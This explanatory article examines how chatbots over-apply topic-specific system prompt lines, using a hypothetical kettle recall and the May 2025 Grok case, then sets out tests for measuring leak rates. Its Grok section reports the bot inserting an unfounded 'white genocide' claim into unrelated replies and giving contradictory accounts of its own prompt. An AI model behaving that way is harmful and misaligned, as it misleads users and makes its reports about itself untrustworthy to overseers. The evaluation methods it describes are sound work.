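# Over-application of topic-specific system prompt instructions to unrelated conversations

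## What a topic-specific instruction is and when it is over-applied

A topic-specific instruction is a line about one subject in a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden text that a deployer uses to instruct the chatbot how to behave. The chatbot over-applies the instruction when it brings up that subject with people who asked about something else. This appeared to happen publicly in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about South Africa.

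The hidden text is called the system prompt, and the company or person who writes it and deploys the chatbot is the operator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, uses "developer" for the same role. A topic-specific instruction is a line in the system prompt that its author intends only for answers on one subject.

In a simple hypothetical example of over-application, a household appliance shop runs an assistant on its website. Someone at the shop adds two sentences to the system prompt: "The K2 kettle has been recalled. Tell customers to stop using it and offer a refund." A customer who has never owned a kettle then asks when the shop opens on Sunday. The assistant replies that customers should stop using the K2 kettle and that the shop will refund it. The reply is accurate and follows the instruction literally, but it doesn't answer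 the customer's question.

### What the model receives

The shop's assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues a text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes how a conversation becomes such a text. The shop's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for the operator's instructions, user for the customer's messages, and assistant for the model's earlier replies. Before each reply, a formatting step joins the list into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with markers that show where each message begins. The model then writes the next assistant message as a continuation of the whole sequence.

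The guide's own demonstration happens to show how far one line can reach. Its system message describes a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model explains, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are flying machines and that the answer is none. Nothing in the question had to do with pirates. (The author wanted this, of course: "always" is in the line.)

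By default, the model carries nothing over from one answer to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface operators use to reach Claude models as stateless, meaning that the operator's software sends the full history every time. A beta feature, however, lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for a few minutes, so that the software sends only the new message. The servers can also cache the start of a request, where the system prompt sits ahead of the messages, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that they reuse it as long as it stays byte-for-byte identical. These features save transmission and computation, but the system prompt remains part of the model's input, so the customer's tenth message reaches the model underneath the same recall notice as the first.

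### A line that is always there

People who write about system prompts generally treat them as standing orders. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe them as guidelines that last throughout a conversation, whereas requests in users' messages mostly concern the current exchange. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report some consensus that these instructions "apply throughout the context window" (all the text the model works from) and override conflicting instructions in other messages. They point out that models learn this precedence in training rather than having it programmed in directly, so models can get it wrong.

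The operator wants a line such as "reply politely" to apply all the time. The recall notice is different because it stays true all day, but there is rarely a reason to mention it to a customer. The shop has put it in the system prompt, where every line counts as current.

Some prompts state when an instruction applies. Mu and colleagues reproduce one that casts the model as a duck in Baltimore's Inner Harbor with a secret backstory, which it may reveal only when a user says one exact phrase. Anyone can check that condition by comparing two strings. The K2 line has no condition, and other prompts probably contain similar lines, since Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt in the real prompts they collected from two public platforms. A guardrail here is a rule concrete enough for a judge to mark as passed or failed. The average covers rules of every kind, so it doesn't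 show how many concerned a single subject.

According to Neumann and colleagues, operators generally keep system prompts private and most platforms tell their models to conceal them, so users may attribute to the model itself behavior that a particular line in the prompt caused. A customer who asks about Sunday and is told about a kettle can't know that someone edited the system prompt that morning.

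### The definition and its three forms

Over-application is following a topic-specific instruction in a conversation that the instruction's author did not mean it to cover. An assistant that brings up kettles because its training data was full of them has a different problem, since it is not following an instruction. The instruction's scope is what its author intended, which may be narrower than its literal wording.

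Queries that the author meant the instruction to cover are on-topic, and all others are off-topic. A single answer in which over-application shows is a leak. (Anyone who wants to put numbers on the problem needs the hit rate, which is the share of on-topic queries where the model applies the instruction, and the false alarm rate, which is the same share for off-topic queries.)

Leaks come in three forms:

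- **Open mention.** The assistant gives the Sunday hours and then adds that the shop has recalled the K2. The customer gets the answer, plus a puzzle.
- **Slant.** The kettle never appears, but the subject colours the reply. A customer asks for a wedding present under £50, and the assistant dwells on safety certificates, overheating and how easy it is to return things.
- **Replacement.** The customer gets the recall notice and no opening hours, as in the original example.

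Replacement does the most obvious damage, and customers will complain about it. Slant is the hardest to catch, because a search of the logs for "K2" finds nothing and any one reply about safety certificates looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer can detect it only by comparing the replies with those the assistant gives when the line is absent.

Some evidence from a related failure suggests that the same source can cause both irrelevant mentions and slanted answers. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that store facts about their users and retrieve them later. The models it covers worked stored facts into answers where they were irrelevant, and the stored facts also shifted the tone of replies towards affirmation and endorsement. Stored facts aren't operator instructions, so the result doesn't measure over-application as defined here, but it suggests that checking a prompt only for explicit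 mentions will miss part of the effect.

A conversation can also move away from the instruction's topic partway through. Suppose a customer gets a refund for a K2 and then asks an unrelated question about Sunday. The instruction applied to the refund, but repeating the notice in the answer about Sunday would be a minor over-application. This may be harder for models than a conversation that is unrelated from the start. OpenAI's guidance is that when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant.

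### Behaviour that only looks like over-application

If the shop had written "Begin every reply with the recall notice", the assistant would have sent the Sunday customer the same text and would have been following its instructions correctly. The instruction might still be a bad one, but the shop would be responsible for that.

The same goes for instructions that define the assistant's whole job. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator deploys an agent for a recipe app and a user asks for the latest sports news. The reply that OpenAI approves says that the assistant's field is cooking and offers to find a recipe. Mu and colleagues have a similar case, in which the prompt for a sales email assistant tells it not to engage with other topics. A user asks it to write to Tim Cook for help cancelling an Apple TV subscription, and the response they count as good declines and asks for a product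 and a prospect. Someone who saw these exchanges without the prompts might well report an assistant that can't stop talking about recipes or sales. To tell whether an instruction was over-applied, one needs to see the instruction and have some idea of what it was for.

Refusing too much overlaps with over-applying a topic-specific instruction, but it is a different fault because it can happen even with an empty system prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, lists signs of over-refusal: refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, adding too many warnings, and mistaking a request for a harmful one because of superficial features.

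Over-application can look like over-caution when the instruction is a prohibition. Their document gives the example of an airline whose prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to", probably so that passengers don't rely on the chatbot to predict flight delays. If a passenger asks how to claim for a suitcase soaked by rain and the assistant says it can't discuss the weather, this is over-application in the form of replacement, because the airline's line caused the refusal in a conversation the airline had no reason to restrict. Deleting the line and asking again would distinguish this from over-caution.

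The assistant can also make the opposite error and never mention the recall when a customer says that her K2 is leaking. *ContextAdapt* (2026) reports rates for both errors in a related setting, where a model must decide whether a documented professional exception to a default rule applies. Its models over-triggered (invoked the exception when its conditions were not met) in 1.3% of relevant responses and under-triggered in 3.5%. There is little reason to expect similar rates for the kettle, because those exceptions came with written conditions and the K2 instruction has none.

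### When "unrelated" is unclear

The Sunday question is easy because no plausible shopkeeper would want the notice there. Other queries are harder because the customer doesn't say which product they mean. If a customer asks how to descale a kettle and it is a K2, helpful instructions will have her boiling vinegar in a kettle the shop wants returned. Another customer might write that "the thing I bought in March" smells of burning, which could mean a K2 or a hairdryer.

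What counts as off-topic here depends on whom the shop was trying to reach, which isn't stated in the two sentences. The table lists three intentions that would each have led to the same line.

| Query | The shop means people who bring up the K2 | The shop means anyone who may own a K2 | The shop means every customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| My K2 is leaking | on-topic | on-topic | on-topic |
| How do I descale a kettle? | off-topic | on-topic | on-topic |
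| The thing I bought in March smells of burning | off-topic | on-topic | on-topic |
| Which kettle should I buy? | off-topic | doubtful | on-topic |
| When do you open on Sunday? | off-topic | off-topic | on-topic |

The behavior in the right-hand column can be reasonable when the instruction concerns something serious. If the K2 had started house fires, a shop might want the assistant to tell everyone about the recall. In that case, answering the question about Sunday hours with a recall notice would be wrong only because it left out the hours.

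*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes errors like those in the middle rows, in a content moderation system that looks up stored rules to help a model classify what people write. Some errors came from rules that nearly matched the text but had overly broad triggers or missing exclusions. In one case, the text was about a person who was exhausted and cried at a desk unnoticed. The model correctly read it as ordinary sadness on its own, but assigned a more serious mental-health risk when given the retrieved rule. Those rules came from a lookup and not from a standing prompt, but the descaling question is the same sort of near-match, because the appliance is the right kind but its model is unknown.

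The companies that train these models don't accept literal obedience as the standard. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. Askell and colleagues want the model to work out what the operator would most plausibly want, and they compare it to a new employee who follows a manager's instruction sensibly without being told the reason. "Tell customers to stop using it" literally covers every customer, and the shop should have written a better line, but a new employee who found the K2 note by the till would not read it out to people asking about Sunday.

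OpenAI's formal procedure is less help than one might hope. The model should gather every instruction that may be relevant and then discard those that don't apply, because they conflict with something of higher authority, because a later message at the same level has superseded them, or because they look like mistakes. The Sunday question fits none of these neatly. It doesn't conflict with the recall notice, since one reply can hold both, and a customer's message ranks below the shop's and so can't supersede it. That leaves the appeal to intent to do the work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also invokes the letter and spirit of instructions, but for cases where they conflict. (This is the procedure as of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on August 18, 2026, and name no change to it, though they mention small edits without describing them.)

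Sometimes nobody can tell from an instruction's text what the operator intended. Askell and colleagues give the example of an operator who writes "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and a user who writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not considered French speakers, or may have wanted English regardless of the user's language. If the rest of the prompt gives no clue, Askell and colleagues suggest answering formally in both languages. The descaling question allows a similar compromise. The assistant can explain how to descale a kettle and add that if the kettle is a K2, the customer should stop using it and ask for a refund. That is the best available answer under the middle column of the table and a mild leak under the left-hand column. Anyone counting leaks has to ask the shop which column it meant, and the shop may not have considered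 the question before.

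## Judging a reported case: Grok in May 2025

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone on X can ask this version of Grok a question by mentioning @grok under a post, and it replies publicly. That day people asked it about a baseball pitcher's pay, HBO Max's name change and a budget bill, and got remarks about attacks on white farmers and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer".

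From outside, the Grok case looks like the kettle notice on a much larger scale. Whether it was over-application depends on what the instruction said and what its author wanted. As far as press reports show, xAI did not publish the instruction.

There is no good evidence for the genocide claim. In *Gerntholtz and Others v Pieterse N.O and Others*, a South African High Court ruling on a bequest to a white supremacist group, Judge Allie (2025) called such a genocide "clearly imagined and not real". The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) adds that some killings of white farmers have had racial motives, but that such crimes are not a disproportionate share of the country's murders.

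### What the bot wrote

Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About "White Genocide"* reproduces several exchanges. In one, a user asked for "analysis" of a video in which a piglet shows off her blankets, and Grok replied with a long paragraph on farm attacks and land reform. When the user objected that the video was about a pig, Grok apologised and agreed. It then wrote, "On that topic, claims of white genocide in South Africa lack evidence," and added several more sentences on farm attacks.

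The bot responded similarly to the question about the pitcher, Max Scherzer. According to Quartz, it gave part of an answer about his salary, turned to racial violence in South Africa, apologised when the user complained, and then raised the subject again. Fast Company's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot faces backlash over white genocide claims* (2025) quotes a reply about Scherzer that seems to ignore the question, so the bot may have answered more than once. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that CNBC also found the bot apologising and then returning to the subject under posts about cartoons and landscapes.

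In a stranger case, a user asked for context on a video of Mike Johnson, speaker of the US House of Representatives, discussing the budget bill. Grok answered that it couldn't validate the claim because the user hadn't named a bill, and added, "The context mentions 'Kill the Boer' and white genocide in South Africa". Harrison Dupré notes that neither the user nor anyone in the video had mentioned South Africa.

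Other replies answered the question first. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reports that when a baseball podcast asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, the bot gave a figure for his season and went on, "Regarding the South African context". In *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries*, Gold describes a request for a pirate-style reply. The bot complied, then changed the subject to farm attacks while staying in pirate dialect. So some leaks were open mentions attached to a usable answer, and others, like the first reply about the pig, replaced the answer.

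### Sorting the evidence

The replies are the strongest evidence because journalists and researchers could trigger them directly. Gizmodo's staff asked "@grok is this true?" under a comedy writer's old photo of his puppy and got a paragraph on farm murders, which they print in *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'*. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked the same question about a photo from a dog show and got much the same answer, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Most of the replies have since been deleted from X, and Landymore warns in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that he couldn't verify every screenshot in circulation.

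It is much less clear how often this happened. Gizmodo also tried a recent *Time* article and a famous joke post about spending $3,600 on candles, and got normal answers to both. Gold found that many of that afternoon's replies were relevant. People share the strange replies and ignore the ordinary ones, and these reports give no totals, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated from them.

xAI's own statement is the next best thing. On the Thursday the company said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 the previous morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". VentureBeat printed the statement and pointed out that xAI gave no technical detail of what had changed. A company has little to gain by inventing a fault in its own prompt, so that part deserves some trust. (The word "unauthorised"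 is more convenient for xAI, which had also blamed an employee for a prompt change in February.) Publishing Grok's prompts was among the controls that xAI promised, but according to The Decoder it had already restored the earlier version. One wouldn't expect to find the line in a prompt published after the repair.

Before xAI's statement came out, people had suggested other causes, including extra training on the subject and outsiders flooding the system with poisoned data. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a change to the model itself would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions. The behaviour came and went within a day, which supports his point about speed, but his point about relevance is weaker. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told the same outlet that careless fine-tuning (further training on a small set of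 examples) can make a model apply a new pattern too widely. He also recalled that Anthropic had once altered a version of Claude so that it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to unrelated questions. The range of affected topics therefore doesn't prove that the prompt was at fault, and the main evidence that it was is xAI's statement.

The most quoted evidence is also the weakest. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and *New York Times* columnist, posted a screenshot in which Grok gave what it called the verbatim instruction from its system prompt. Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reproduces the text. The model is to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and acknowledge that the issue is complex "when responding to queries", and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". The text also calls for more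 primary data, scepticism about mainstream narratives that dismiss the claims, and no support for violence. Grok's account is the only source for the words "even if the query is unrelated".

### Grok as a witness to its own prompt

Grok gave several accounts of its instructions, and they can't all be true. In some replies it wrote that it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real. Gold quotes another reply in which it denied this outright, and one from the same thread in which it attributed the earlier statement to "specific user-provided facts". When CNN asked why the subject kept coming up, Grok replied that it had failed to move away from an incorrect topic once it had introduced it. In replies that International Business Times quotes from the *Guardian*, it wrote that xAI had told it to address the subject "specifically in the context of South Africa", and that raising it elsewhere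 "was a mistake". That last account contradicts the alleged prompt, which was meant to make Grok raise the subject elsewhere.

A model can copy out its system prompt, since the prompt is part of the text it continues. It can also write a plausible prompt that it never received, and the two look the same. Tufekci made this point about her own screenshot in a column that Simanaitis (2025) quotes, where she thought it "just as possible that there was no system prompt at all", or not that one. xAI's statement makes it unlikely that there was no system prompt, but leaves open whether the real one differed from the one in her screenshot.

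A model's explanations of its behaviour deserve even less trust than copied text. A system prompt contains instructions but no record of how they affected earlier answers, so a model explaining why it keeps mentioning something has to compose the explanation from whatever else is available. In Grok's case, that included the public argument about Grok. Landymore notes that the bot cited users' posts and media reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. After xAI's statement, VentureBeat found it blaming "some rogue employee".

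The alleged prompt matches the replies in odd details, which is some evidence that it is real. Fast Company reports that under a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the bot wrote, without being asked, that it did not condone violence and would "need primary evidence to form a clear view". In the reply about the puppy, it wrote that mainstream sources can play down real fears. The replies and the screenshot would match like this if one hidden text lay behind both, but also if Grok had inferred a prompt from its earlier replies. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta whom Landymore quotes, thought that the wording was not real and that the bot had pieced together a scenario from the available evidence.

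The match also gives the least support to the most important part, the phrase about unrelated queries. When someone asks a chatbot why it keeps talking about South Africa, an instruction to talk about South Africa everywhere is the obvious explanation for it to make up. The match gives some support to the parts about scepticism and primary data, which a model would be less likely to make up unprompted. A better test would have been to repeat the request in fresh conversations while the change was live, with the bot's access to X and the web switched off. Identical wording each time would have pointed to copying from the prompt.

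### A line about one topic, applied to everything

If xAI is right that text in the prompt caused the replies, somebody may have written a line about how to answer questions on South Africa, which the model then applied to baseball. Golbeck thought something like this had happened. She told the Associated Press that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so that it came up "a lot more often than it was supposed to". She called it hard-coded because the answers made nearly identical points, which would be expected from any fixed text in the input, whatever its instructions were.

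Over-application best fits the replies in which the bot did what the user asked and then added the subject, as with Henderson's statistics and the pirate. It also fits the normal answers, since a model that is bad at judging relevance would still get many cases right. xAI's wording is compatible with over-application but doesn't establish it. "A specific response on a political topic" could mean a set answer for people who ask about the topic, or one to give everyone.

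*Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, which Foulds, Feldman and Pan published in The Conversation in June 2025, offers some indirect support. They report that independent researchers obtained similar replies using a line that told the model always to regard the claims as true. Telling a model what to believe about a subject is different from telling it to raise the subject. If the researchers also got such replies to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball and puppies, that would show that a line about belief can produce the behaviour, though not that xAI's prompt contained one.

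To confirm that this was over-application, an investigator would need the system prompt line and some record of what its author wanted, such as a message to a colleague or a note attached to the change. Running the same model on unrelated posts with and without the line would then show whether the line was responsible.

### A line that asked for it everywhere

If the alleged prompt is genuine, Grok was mostly following its instructions, and the fault lies with whoever wrote them. A shop would likewise be at fault if it instructed its bot to include the recall notice in every reply.

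Tufekci first read the screenshot more charitably to the prompt's author. In the post that Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* reproduces, she suggested that xAI had written an instruction about the narrative but worded it to cover "responding to queries" in general, so Grok also applied it to questions about HBO Max. That would be a drafting error, and a model that followed the broad wording would still be over-applying the instruction. The later phrase, "even if the query is unrelated", rules out this reading because nobody writes that by accident. Whether Grok was over-applying the instruction or obeying it therefore depends on that phrase, and Grok is the only source for it.

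If the prompt demanded a mention everywhere, one might expect replies that ignored the question. The normal replies to Gizmodo are only weak evidence against such a demand, since models don't follow every instruction every time. A bigger problem is that the alleged prompt also included an instruction to accept the narrative as real, which the bot often didn't follow. In its second reply about the pig, it wrote that "no genocide is confirmed". The model would have had to follow the instruction about unrelated queries while disregarding the one about belief. That is possible, particularly if its training worked against the belief, but it makes the alleged prompt a less convincing explanation than it first appears.

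The apologies don't show whether Grok had an instruction to raise the subject or was misapplying an instruction about how to handle it. Either instruction, if it remained in the input, would bring the subject back after every apology. Also, once Grok has written a paragraph about South Africa under a video of a pig, the thread is partly about South Africa, so the next reply has a reason to return to the subject that the first one lacked.

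If the original line was an instruction to mention the topic in unrelated replies, that would be nearly enough to confirm this explanation, because the author's intent would be fairly clear.

### Text that the model took for the post

Some replies are hard to explain by either kind of instruction. The bot's remark about the budget bill, that "the context" mentioned South Africa, reads like a description of material it had been given to discuss. The Atlantic reports that when a user asked who was sitting next to Timothée Chalamet in a photo from a basketball game, the bot replied that the post "discusses South African politics". The New Republic's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Can't Stop Talking About White Genocide* (2025) quotes the clearest case, a reply to someone who had asked about a technique for clearing the sinuses. The bot treated the user's question as off-topic, objecting that it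 "seems unrelated to the provided analysis on white genocide in South Africa".

To explain this, Fraser speculated that a separate program, which could search X and the web, wrote a "Post Analysis" that xAI's software then inserted into Grok's input. Grok had referred to such an analysis in several replies. If somebody had given the instruction to that program rather than to Grok, Grok would have received commentary on South Africa labelled as an analysis of the user's post, and its own system prompt would have contained nothing unusual.

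This would also explain a reply about *Invincible*, a comic book series. According to The New Republic, a user asked Grok to identify the series from an image, and Grok described the image as a protest with many white crosses. The alleged prompt doesn't mention crosses. But Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had recently shared a post claiming that white crosses along a South African road represented murdered white people, and Gizmodo found that Grok had fact-checked it at a user's request. Material about that post may have been included in the input for other replies, although the model could also have known about the crosses from its training.

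xAI's statement doesn't exclude any of this. The company located the change in "the Grok response bot's prompt", and people use "prompt" both for the system prompt and for everything the model receives. Even Guzdial, whom 404 Media cites in support of the system-prompt theory, described xAI as adding text in front of whatever users sent, which is compatible with either meaning.

If the model mistook the text for part of the post, then Grok was answering about the wrong material rather than over-applying an instruction, though the program that wrote the analysis might have over-applied one a step earlier. The complete input for a single bad reply would settle the question, if it included the markers that show which part came from xAI and which from the user. The system prompt alone might not be enough, because it could contain nothing unusual.

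### How far the case can be used

In June 2025, Foulds, Feldman and Pan still described the actual prompt as unknown. The similar replies that independent researchers obtained don't rule out any of the three explanations. Over-application is a reasonable suspicion, and perhaps the most natural reading of xAI's sentence, but the replies about "the provided analysis" are a strong reason not to treat it as established.

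If xAI's statement is accurate, the episode is evidence that adding text about one subject to a deployed chatbot's prompt can, within hours, bring that subject into answers about almost anything. When users complained, Grok apologized and then raised the subject again, so correcting it in the conversation was no substitute for removing the text. The episode doesn't show how often ordinary topic-specific instructions leak into unrelated conversations, because the evidence is a collection of striking replies to one change in one product.

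The case is also a poor guide to wording. If the author wanted the line used only for questions about South Africa, a scope clause (a phrase specifying when an instruction applies) might have prevented the trouble. If the author wanted it used everywhere, the line already had a scope clause and the bot followed it. If the text arrived disguised as part of the post, a better-worded system prompt might have made no difference.

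People have also used the alleged text to explain another incident. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, calling it a claim from mainstream sources. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect of the instruction to distrust mainstream narratives about South Africa. That is possible, but that instruction, too, is known only from Grok. Newsday reports that the prompt xAI put on GitHub the same day told the bot to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A general instruction like that could have produced the remark without any instruction about South Africa.

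xAI was more forthcoming two months later. After the bot posted other objectionable replies on 8 July 2025, the company used ablation, which means removing or altering parts of a prompt and comparing the answers, and published three lines that it held responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces them. One told the bot not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Outsiders could read those lines and argue about them, which they have not been able to do with the line from May.

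## Measuring whether an instruction stays on its subject

The reports about Grok gave no false alarm rate, but the kettle shop can estimate one for its own assistant. It has the system prompt, so it can ask the assistant any question both with and without the recall notice. It can use on-topic queries to estimate the hit rate and off-topic queries to estimate the false alarm rate.

The shop needs both rates, because an assistant that never mentions the recall has no false alarms. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a closely related failure, in which facts about a user, stored in the system prompt, turn up in answers to unrelated questions. It tested 18 models on 200 queries where certain stored facts were irrelevant and 100 where the model needed them. GPT-4o failed 13% of the irrelevant cases and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18%, but GPT-4o also failed to make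 full use of the facts in 53% of the cases that called for them, compared with only 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o probably brought up irrelevant facts less often because it used the stored facts less overall.

### Choosing the queries

The shop should write three lists of queries. On-topic queries come from people the notice is for, and their wording should vary as much as real customers' wording does. Off-topic queries cover everything else the assistant handles, such as opening hours, delivery and wedding presents. Borderline queries include questions about descaling an unspecified kettle or a burning smell from "the thing I bought in March". The shop has to decide the right answers to these before it sees any output, or it will be tempted to define a leak in a way that excludes whatever the assistant did.

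Off-topic queries should come from real customer messages if the shop has them. An employee who makes up 3,000 off-topic questions in an afternoon will probably write several hundred versions of the question about Sunday. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding no leaks on one kind of query doesn't limit how high the leak rate could be on another kind, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

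Borderline queries are an efficient way to find leaks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that models' failures on templated maths problems follow patterns, so concentrating tests on the failure-prone problems takes far fewer runs than sampling evenly. Leaks probably cluster too, in queries about kettles or refunds that the instruction doesn't cover. But the leak rate on borderline queries is not the rate customers encounter, so it needs to be reported separately.

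Most of the test can use single messages. Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their queries at the end of longer conversations and got failure rates close to those for single messages. But the earlier messages either led up to the query or had nothing to do with it. Neither case covers a customer who gets a K2 refund and then asks about Sunday, so the shop should add some conversations like that.

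### Running each query with and without the line

Each query goes to the assistant twice, once under the full system prompt and once under the same prompt without the two sentences about the K2. The second set of answers gives a background rate, because the assistant may well bring up refunds or electrical safety without those sentences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends taking the difference between the two results for each query, so that variation between easy and hard queries cancels out.

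Pulipaka and colleagues used a similar control, shuffling the stored facts between test cases so that each query came with facts meant for another query. Failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The original facts therefore caused most of the failures, but at the lower end of that range, half would have happened anyway.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a leak one time and a normal answer the next. The shop should run each query several times with the live assistant's settings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against turning down the randomness to make results look steadier. Doing so would also mean testing the assistant under different settings from the ones customers will use.

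The measured failure rate depends on how repeated answers are counted. Pulipaka and colleagues count a query as failed if any one of three answers fails, so a 2% chance of a leak per answer becomes nearly 6% per query if the answers are independent. Their median failure rate of 53% partly reflects this rule. They also sought out queries on which models failed, so the figure doesn't show how often stored facts leak in ordinary use.

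### Marking the answers

The judge, whether a person or another language model, should see the customer's question and the assistant's reply but not the system prompt, and shouldn't know which run the reply came from. A judge who has just read a recall notice for a kettle will tend to see references to it where there are none. The judge still needs a list of things to look for: the K2, a recall, advice to stop using a product, or a refund that nobody asked about.

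Gupta and Tanwisuth (*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, 2026) hid even the user's question from their judge. This removes one more source of bias, but they acknowledge that such a judge can't always tell whether an answer was right. That would be a problem for the shop, because offering a refund isn't a leak if the customer asked for one, and a judge that can't see the question may not know whether they did.

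Slant needs a comparison. The judge gets the two answers to the wedding-present question in random order and picks the one that gives more weight to faults, safety and returns. If the notice has no effect, the judge should pick the answer written under it about half the time. Over 500 queries, chance alone would rarely move that share more than 4 or 5 points from 50%, so 60% would be good evidence of slant. (Researchers who study how irrelevant words colour a model's output have a metric for such comparisons, called Leak-Rate.)

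Two checks on the procedure take little effort. The first is to compare two batches of answers from the same prompt. Any difference beyond chance means that something is wrong with the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check on two samples of the same model. The second is to include a case with a known effect. The earlier method that the paper's instrument adapts did this too. For the shop, the case could be a prompt that orders the assistant to mention the recall in every reply. If the judge doesn't mark nearly all of those replies, it will miss leaks elsewhere.

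A judge that wrongly marks even a few clean answers will swamp a low leak rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard correction:

true rate ≈ (marked rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the judge marks, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it leaves unmarked. The shop can estimate both from a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose they are 90% and 99%. If the true leak rate is 2%, the judge will mark about 2.8% of off-topic answers, and the formula recovers the 2%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the judge will mark about 1.1%, nearly all of them by mistake, and a small error in the estimated specificity will make the corrected rate unreliable. At that level it is easier for a person to read every marked answer, which would be about 33 out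 of 3,000 off-topic answers.

Reading the marked answers won't reveal the leaks that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automated judges of customer-facing transaction agents, reports that one judge caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It concludes that a near-zero defect rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. A text search for "K2" will catch most explicit mentions, but someone also has to read a sample of the unmarked answers to find slant.

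### Discriminability and criterion

Suppose the shop tests two wordings of the notice. Wording A is the original pair of sentences. Wording B puts "IMPORTANT" in front and says that customers must hear about the recall. With invented numbers, A has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and B has 99% and 8%. B tells more K2 owners about the recall but also tells more of everyone else, so the rates don't make it obvious whether B made the assistant better at recognising relevant queries or just more likely to mention the recall in any conversation.

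Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats the assistant as if it scored every query for how relevant the recall is and mentioned the recall whenever the score passed a threshold. On-topic queries tend to score higher than off-topic ones, but the scores in each group form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap a little. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means that the assistant is biased against mentioning the recall, and a negative c means that it is biased towards mentioning it.

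With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z (NORM.S.INV in Excel) converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive numbers, and smaller ones give negative numbers. For wording A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.02) is −2.054, so d′ is about 3.70 and c about 0.20. For wording B, z(0.99) is 2.326 and z(0.08) is −1.405, so d′ is about 3.73 and c about −0.46. The assistant tells the queries apart about equally well under both wordings, but it applies the instruction more readily under B.

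A single accuracy figure would hide this. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies the same formulas to a model's decision whether to use a tool, which can go wrong in the same two ways as the decision whether to mention a subject. On one test, two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have, so the remedy for one would make the other worse.

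The numbers need some care:

- Wordings are comparable only on the same queries. As Dong and colleagues point out, a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples. If the shop moves ten borderline questions into its off-topic list, both d′ and c may change although the assistant hasn't.
- The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on 168,000 trials of telling correct facts from incorrect ones, and the widths were unequal in all three. When they are, d′ can shift with the threshold, so nobody should read anything into a gap as small as 3.70 against 3.73.
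- A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite. The usual fix, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also use, is to add 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. But this makes d′ depend on the size of the test. Zero leaks in 3,000 queries gives a d′ about 1.0 higher than zero leaks in 100, for the same hit rate.

The results are also specific to the model tested. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, fell on opposite sides of the neutral point, one biased against approving an action and the other biased toward it. A shop should expect to measure again when its supplier updates the model.

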